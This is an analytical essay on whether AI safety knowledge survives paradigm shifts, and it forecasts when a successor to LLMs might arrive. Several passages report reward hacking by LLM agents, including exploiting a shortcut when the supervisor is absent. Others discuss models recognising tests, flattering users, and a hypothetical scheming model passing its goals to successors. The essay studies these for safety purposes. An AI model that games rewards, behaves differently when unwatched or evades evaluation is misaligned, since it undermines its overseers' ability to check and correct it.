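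In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) returned to the old gridworlds, converting them into text and giving them to LLMs without explaining the goals. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini started stepping back and forth over one arrow and continued after writing that it had been doing so. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed the laps.

Some of these failures may have come from not knowing the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though the reasoning model had scored 48 without being told. The reasoning model also did very well on the interruption test, but only because it mistook the square that switched it off for an object it should collect.

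The training experiments give stronger evidence about RL. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no comparable gap between them. Afterwards, the visible reward was much higher than the hidden score:

| World | Model size | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 7 and 14 billion parameters | About 22 | About 0 |
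| Absent supervisor | 7 billion, in two of three runs | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |

In the absent-supervisor world, 40 is roughly the highest possible visible reward. A model that always took the shortcut could not score that high, because it would lose points the half of the time that the supervisor was present. The largest model had therefore probably learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was absent, which is the behaviour Leike and colleagues designed the test to catch. Çağatan and Zhao instead interpret the result as the model settling on the shortcut before it found the safe route. They had to stop these runs early because of the cost.

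The tests transferred to LLMs better than the remedies did. RL agents often get stuck because they haven't explored enough, and a common fix is to reward them for varied behaviour. On the LLMs, a small reward of this kind made no difference to the cheating, and a larger one made them write nonsense. Neither more detailed feedback on individual steps nor asking the models to explore helped. Çağatan and Zhao think the cause is different in LLMs, which already understand enough to find an obvious source of reward immediately and so never try the alternatives.

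These results come from small models in toy worlds, so they do not show how often commercial systems cheat. Companies may also have improved their training since the first models with heavy RL. But the results show that a safety problem can outlast a change of paradigm even when the usual explanation no longer holds and the usual cure no longer works. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain the risks of much newer systems.

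### When early work is worth doing

The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early work is "nearsighted", because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and which work will help. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong part of AI safety, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

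Ord still saw reasons to do some work early. Working out which direction to take is more useful early because a correction then affects everything that follows. People benefit for longer from skills and better organisations if they develop them sooner. Ord also suggested that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in sequence, which also favours starting early, though he was least sure how much of a head start this justified.

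Learning from human preferences fits that last reason well. It took five years and several rounds of research, each building on the one before, to get from simulated robots to a general-purpose assistant. If researchers had waited until chatbots were nearly ready, they would have had to rush those rounds. Ord expected most AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away, which made waiting look safer than it does now.

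One success does not refute Ord's estimate of average value. If 19 out of 20 early projects were worthless and one kept its full value, the average would be 5 percent, well within his range. It is hard to know in advance which project will succeed. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project version of Ord's essay argued that concrete research helps with this, because it teaches people things that theorising cannot. It also attracts researchers who want to work on something real.

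A 2018 essay objected more specifically to the safety research of its time, calling the problem a "paradigmatic gap". In the 1890s, New York had over a hundred thousand horses, and their manure seriously threatened public health. People set up services to cart it away, but the car eventually solved the problem and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes. Some old dangers, such as collisions, remained, but airbags and traffic lights are very different from the ways people protected themselves from runaway horses.

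The essay concluded that AI researchers might be working on a problem that a new paradigm will remove, or might have the right problem but a solution that works only on current systems. It listed features of AI research that could change, including RL, gradient descent and the practice of training a system before releasing it. It suggested that specifying rewards might stop being a problem if enough of these features changed.

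So far, that example has held up poorly. Specifying rewards became a central part of training chatbots, and automatic rewards later made it important in a new way. But most of the listed features have not changed. LLM developers still use gradient descent and do most of their training before release. The essay predicted that most of the features would become obsolete within decades, so it is too early to say that this forecast was wrong.

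### Principles that survive and improvements that add up

If researchers cannot predict the next paradigm, they could look for ideas that do not depend on it. *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022) gives an example from physics. In 1918, Emmy Noether proved that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Her proof applied to classical physics and not to quantum mechanics, but the principle held in both and helped physicists find the new theory.

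The essay gives a discouraging example from AI. Chris Olah's team had done impressive work on the inner workings of image networks, but the author thought the team started again from roughly "square zero" when it moved to transformers, although some skills had probably transferred. Later comparisons of features in transformers and recurrent models suggest that more can carry over, at least between language models.

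The essay also predicted that the next paradigm would arrive in less than five years. By the end of 2026, LLMs were still dominant, but their training had changed a lot. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether heavy RL counts as a new paradigm or an important change within the old one.

The essay treats simplicity and generality as the main signs that an idea will last, but it mostly recommends trusting one's instincts about them, which is hard to turn into a test. Many people in 2017 could have guessed that reward hacking would remain a problem, but it was much less obvious that comparing video clips would lead to a way of training chatbots. *does your paradigm beget new good paradigms* instead asks whether a line of research would still be valuable if its assumptions turned out to be wrong. The early preference experiments pass this test, because people learned from the experiments'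 failures even on tasks that nobody wanted an AI to do.

In a later forum exchange, one participant questioned whether researchers need such principles at all, arguing that many fields advance through small improvements that combine well. Better data, network designs and chips all make AI more capable, and people can work on them separately. Likewise, if ten safety improvements each removed a tenth of a model's remaining bad answers, about 35 percent of the original number would be left.

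The other participant replied that this works only once a field has solved its central problem. If people cannot tell good alignment research from work that merely looks good, small improvements will not fix that, and AI researchers might produce convincing work that fails on the next kind of system. This participant thought the paradigm would almost certainly change before superintelligence. The first participant thought people might not need a new paradigm before handing the research over to capable AI, and guessed that careful use of current methods could reduce the risk from that handover to perhaps 25 percent.

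The history of human feedback supports part of each argument. Small advances did add up, because the drift penalty, larger models and more comparisons together turned a laboratory method into a useful product. But none of them removed the weakness that appeared in the copied summaries. A model that learns from human judgement can still learn to exploit mistakes in that judgement, and in 2025 OpenAI had to deal with a chatbot that flattered its users.

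### How much one change can tell us

Descriptions of problems lasted best in this history. General methods such as human feedback and constrained RL also survived, but only after researchers adapted them. Specific results and remedies were less reliable. Recent experiments on unusual language models and robots show roughly the same pattern, which makes it more believable.

Even so, this is one change of paradigm, and its examples are not independent, because the same few organisations did much of the work, often with the same people. Successful ideas are also easier to trace than abandoned ones. Nobody has a full list of the safety projects under way in 2017, so we cannot calculate what share survived.

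The change was also fairly mild, since both the game-playing agents and the LLMs were neural networks that learned by gradient descent. By Google DeepMind's broad definition, the paradigm did not change. Human feedback carried over to LLMs because it needed only a system that developers could train and behaviour that people could judge. It would be much harder to use on a system that changed its own goals as it learned, or whose plans nobody could follow.

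Old safety research can also regain its value when an old approach to AI returns. Research on reward hacking became more relevant partly because developers added RL to LLMs. If dangerous AI resembles Byrnes's brain-like agents more than it resembles chatbots, work on avoiding side effects and safely interrupting agents, which contributed little to chatbots, might be more useful than some of the work that replaced it.

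Researchers also had time to adapt, and no AI of that period could take control while they did. Going from the first preference experiments on GPT-2 to a model that followed general instructions took three years. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first signs of a new paradigm and superintelligence. On that schedule, even a method that transferred as well as human feedback could arrive too late, unless AI made the research much faster.

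## How soon a new paradigm could arrive, and what language models would contribute

If another paradigm replaces LLMs, the time safety researchers have to adapt will depend on when it appears and how much of the research LLMs can do by then.

### Lindy's Law

Scott Alexander estimated the date in May 2026 using *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. His essay in Astral Codex Ten answers people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. If a paradigm has lasted *T* years, the rule gives this chance of a successor within the next *t* years:

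*t* / (*t* + *T*)

The formula assumes that we are observing the paradigm at a random point in its life. If so, there is a 25 percent chance that at least three quarters of its life is over, in which case it will last at most another third of its current age. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance of that importance has a 25 percent chance of arriving within about five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI often give similar dates.

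The estimate depends heavily on which past advance one counts from. Alexander's family tree of AI methods also includes chain of thought, from 2024. Counting from there gives a 25 percent chance of another advance of that size within eight months, while counting from the first neural networks, about 70 years ago, gives a 25 percent chance within 23 years.

The choice of formula matters less, at least in the short run. The obvious alternative is a constant yearly rate, with new paradigms arriving once every nine years on average:

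| Time from now | Chance of a successor, Lindy's Law | Chance of a successor, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 11% |
| 3 years | 25% | 28% |
| 5 years | 36% | 43% |
| 10 years | 53% | 67% |
| 20 years | 69% | 89% |

Lindy's Law follows from a constant yearly rate if the rate is unknown. Suppose every rate seems equally plausible at first. Each year without a successor makes low rates more likely, and averaging over the remaining possibilities gives exactly the Lindy formula. Lindy's Law therefore allows for the possibility that new paradigms are very rare. It gives a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81 years, whereas the earlier worked example put nearly all of the new paradigm's capability dates within a few years of 15.

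Neither formula accounts for changes in research effort. Discoveries get harder once the easiest ones have been made. Growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, and Alexander thinks AI research has grown fast enough to more than offset it. But most of the new researchers work on LLMs. Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky alternatives while LLMs keep improving, so the field's growth may not add much effort to the search for a successor.

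Turning a new paradigm into a system that can take control would also take time, although someone may already have published the paradigm's founding idea without anyone recognising its importance.

### The bets against LLMs

Much of the case for seeking a new paradigm concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who must log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have travelled more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones but still sometimes inexplicably drive in circles. LLMs cannot drive at all, despite being trained on a great deal of text about driving. Researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever suspect that people learn in some way that scaling up LLMs will not reproduce.

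LeCun's Paris company, AMI Labs, is working on world models that could in principle also help with abstract problems, such as breaking a product launch into smaller steps. Louis Castricato left Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models to found Overworld. He told AP that fundamental research on LLMs was basically over and only applications remained.

By mid-2026, these researchers had shown results much narrower than their ambitions. Overworld was building video game scenes that adapt as a character moves through them. LeCun's design had run a robot, and other world models were producing realistic images and helping to train self-driving cars. Agents could plan by simulating their actions, but only for fairly short, specific tasks. None of these systems rivals LLMs at programming, mathematics or general office work.

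A serious rival could still be close. GPT-2, released in 2019, was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-4 followed four years later. A world model at GPT-2's stage today could improve just as quickly, especially since companies have far more computing power than they did in 2019. Safety researchers might not get to study its early versions, since Transformer notes that at least one startup pursuing an alternative to LLMs won't tell anyone what it is doing.

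Commercial incentives could also hide progress. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed whether developers could turn LLMs into systems that keep learning after release. One argued that companies have little reason to do this while they train a new model every few months, since each customer's version would start over after every upgrade. Another pointed out that an assistant that needed a hundred times as many corrections as a person would be useless at work. Such a system might attract little investment until it learned almost as efficiently as people do.

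### Whether progress on LLMs is slowing

A clear slowdown in LLMs would make the search for alternatives more urgent, but evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has not slowed. Some of that evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

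If the losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

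The acceleration may be temporary. Forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less of it to automation. The fall to 0.76 averages about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, which is between the old rate and the new one.

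The measurement may also be misleading. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, because OpenAI's test set is small and the company changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in his reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports these figures from the comparison:

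| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to RL. Someone tracking only text-prediction loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

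Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This gives some support to Byrnes's view that new ideas can matter more than bigger computers. But the improvements so far have come within the current paradigm, and even large gains in efficiency do not imply that researchers are close to finding a brain-like algorithm.

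Anthropic's capability scores have been rising faster too. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report to protect its trade secrets, as Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

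Other interpretations fit the published scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and suggested that Anthropic's large Mythos model had caused a single jump, after which progress was about 1.6 times as fast as before, which would be a milder acceleration.

Tests may exaggerate how useful models are because they only include tasks a computer can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. So the dispute is mostly about how fast LLMs are improving at real work, and neither side's data show that they have stopped improving.

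### What fast progress implies about a successor

Rapid improvement is perhaps only weak evidence that LLMs can reach the danger point, because a technology can improve quickly until shortly before it reaches its limit. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that LLMs can reach the danger point. If they can, we might expect a 90 percent chance of seeing no slowdown by now. If they can't, the chance might still be 60 percent, because they could stall later. Seeing no slowdown would then raise that 50 percent only to 60 percent.

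In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. If that rate continued, effective computing power would increase a thousandfold by the end of the decade. But they think the current paradigm might equally well reach its limits by then. They list a paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, so a new paradigm could still matter even if LLMs reach AGI first.

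Alexander makes the stronger claim that a new paradigm would probably start where LLMs stop and continue at the same rate. He expects that if scaling stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had. If he is right, someone could forecast AI progress by extending the LLM trend without knowing what would replace LLMs.

OpenAI's recent history fits this picture. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. There was no obvious gap in progress as one source replaced the other. But these models kept everything they had learned in pretraining, and a system that learned in a completely different way might have to start from much less.

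Companies will switch only when a new system offers something LLMs can't, so the best available AI is unlikely to get worse. After the switch, the new system could stall too, or it could make the sudden jump that Byrnes expects. If companies had no promising alternative to LLMs, the confusion could last for years.

If Alexander is right, uncertainty about the paradigm hardly affects the capability date, so it no longer makes the two dates move together. In the worked example, the new paradigm took longer to align but also longer to become dangerous. If the new paradigm instead continued the LLM capability trend, researchers would lose much of their safety knowledge without gaining extra time to replace it.

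### LLMs as researchers

LLMs could make a new paradigm arrive sooner by helping to invent it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents' success rate varied a lot by type of task. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

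Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Claude has led 26 percent of this work since August and taken some part in more than 90 percent. The 74 percent that Claude doesn't lead still limits the overall speedup. If AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only a third faster.

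If LLMs doubled the speed of the search for a new paradigm, the next three years would cover as much ground as six years of past research, and Lindy's Law would give a 40 percent chance of a successor within those three years instead of 25 percent. But METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed is based on LLMs' capability scores, and AI may be less useful for finding something fundamentally different.

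Ord doubts that today's systems can do this. In his July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that AI research involves choosing experiments, noticing conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and that AI has not shown these strategic abilities. AI could accelerate progress enormously if progress is mostly a matter of small adjustments, but faster programming will help much less if it depends on rare ideas, such as the original idea of building AI from networks of simple connected units.

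The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Ord was impressed when an AI disproved a famous conjecture in geometry with a proof that connected two areas nobody had known were related. But he thinks it takes more creativity to decide which questions are worth asking, or to found a new branch of mathematics. AI has since proved many more results, which shows that it can solve very hard problems once somebody has stated them. These results are less relevant to Ord's doubt about whether AI can come up with the problems.

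Pachocki is more optimistic about what AI can discover. He notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Those advances would improve LLMs, so LLMs might become dangerous sooner, leaving less time for a different paradigm to overtake them.

Such discoveries could come faster and faster if better AI kept speeding up research on its successors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord thinks such an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. He argues that even if AI had all the skills of human researchers, progress might level off because of the growing difficulty of the work or some more basic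 limit. He gave this view four months before METR published its report, which found no clear bottleneck so far, though Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

### Why the relative speed-up matters

LLMs could also help researchers rebuild the safety knowledge lost in a paradigm change. Whether this makes up for faster capability progress depends on which kind of research speeds up more.

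Suppose a promising new system would take 24 months to become dangerous, and researchers would need 48 months to rebuild their safety methods for it. Without AI's help, they would be halfway through when the danger arrived. These invented figures show how different speed-ups would change that:

| Speed-up in capability research | Speed-up in safety research | Months until the system is dangerous | Months to rebuild safety methods | Share rebuilt when the danger arrives |
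|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.4 | 4.8 | 50% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.4 | 9.6 | 25% |
| 5 times | 10 times | 4.8 | 4.8 | 100% |

If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety is 2.4 months late instead of 24, but researchers have still rebuilt only half of what they need when the system becomes dangerous. If safety research speeds up half as much as capability research, safety is about 7 months late, which is still a shorter delay than without AI, but researchers are even less prepared. The reset becomes less harmful only if AI helps safety research more than capability research.

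There is much less evidence about safety research. The published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combine many kinds of work and do not show how much faster alignment research has become. Ord thinks AI may help more with programming and capabilities than with alignment or governance. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that those areas will progress fast enough to make it safe to speed up pre-training as much as possible.

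One likely reason is that a computer can't check whether an AI is safe as easily as it can mark a capability test. To illustrate how much such checks matter, Ord points out that an AI learning to run a profitable café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

AI already does some safety work on a scale that people could not match. At Anthropic, automated monitors examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Infobae. Kaplan thinks that making these monitors more capable as other models grow can help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment. This supervision is useful, but it isn't evidence that AI can work out how to align an unfamiliar kind of system.

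Companies could give safety research more of their AI labour. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Cotra discussed using AI for safety work while AI was also accelerating AI research, and warned that competition might make it very hard for companies to stick to this plan. Safety took up 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Under Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, doubling the speed of safety research would take about eight times as much computing power, or roughly 47 percent of the total. Moving that much computing power to safety would also slow capability research, which would help safety catch up.

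People may also become a bottleneck. Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. That loss might not matter much if the result is a faster program that anyone can test, but it matters more if the researcher later has to judge whether an unfamiliar system is safe.

### Misaligned or overconfident help

LLMs that did most of the research on a new paradigm would also influence the goals of the resulting AI systems. Ord imagines GPT-8 scheming while it designs GPT-9 and passing on its own goals, so that a single misaligned model compromises every later one. A change of paradigm could make this harder to notice, because people would know less about what a safe version of the new system should look like. Aligning LLMs therefore still matters even if they never become able to take control themselves.

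An LLM could cause serious trouble without scheming. Ord says that current models tend to give answers that users find convincing. In July 2026, he expected an hour's conversation with one to include at least one blatant error, and others that only a specialist would notice. He suspects that as models learn to avoid the mistakes people can catch, some of their answers are becoming vaguer and harder to disprove, rather than more accurate.

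Suppose a company used LLMs to rebuild its safety knowledge after a change of paradigm and believed that it had finished, but half of the new protection didn't work. In the earlier example based on Gan's numbers, the hazard would be 7.6 times as high as the company thought. The company could slow down if it knew about the gap, but it would have no reason to if it trusted its LLMs, so their bad research could be more dangerous than no research.

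Measures of LLM behaviour provide only limited reassurance. On Anthropic's automated tests, larger models in its latest generation received lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. More capable models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they have better methods, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

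Ord would go further and ban research that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. He thinks such research could be among the most harmful ever done if it also made AI considerably more capable. A ban would help preserve one safety method that might otherwise disappear, and it might steer companies away from some of the hardest paradigms to supervise.

### Broad timelines

Because experts disagree so much about dates, Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should spread probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. In his interview with Wiblin, he called the date it arrives "the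 deadline for alignment", so it is close to the capability date.

Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon have given wide ranges of dates. In March 2026, Ord described a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance to dates beyond 2050. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, he was saying that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all. His change of view is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but such a large shift in eight months also shows how uncertain the timing is.

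Ord's range covers different kinds of AI as well as different dates. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects its main technologies to resemble today's. They could change substantially by 2035, since LLMs and transformers didn't exist nine years before he wrote. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he thinks AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs.

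Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive affects which safety projects are worth starting. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20 percent, so a five-year project loses only about a fifth of its expected value to the risk of finishing too late. The project's other advantages could easily outweigh that loss. He recommends that the field as a whole prepare for both early and late arrival, with different people specialising in each.

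Ord's discount covers only the chance that AI arrives before a project finishes. A five-year project that works only on LLMs could also finish in time and still be about the wrong kind of system. By Lindy's Law, the chance of another advance as big as the transformer in those five years is 36 percent. Work on LLMs that pays off within a year or two is less exposed to both risks. For slower projects, it is worth giving up some immediate usefulness for methods that would still work after a change of paradigm.
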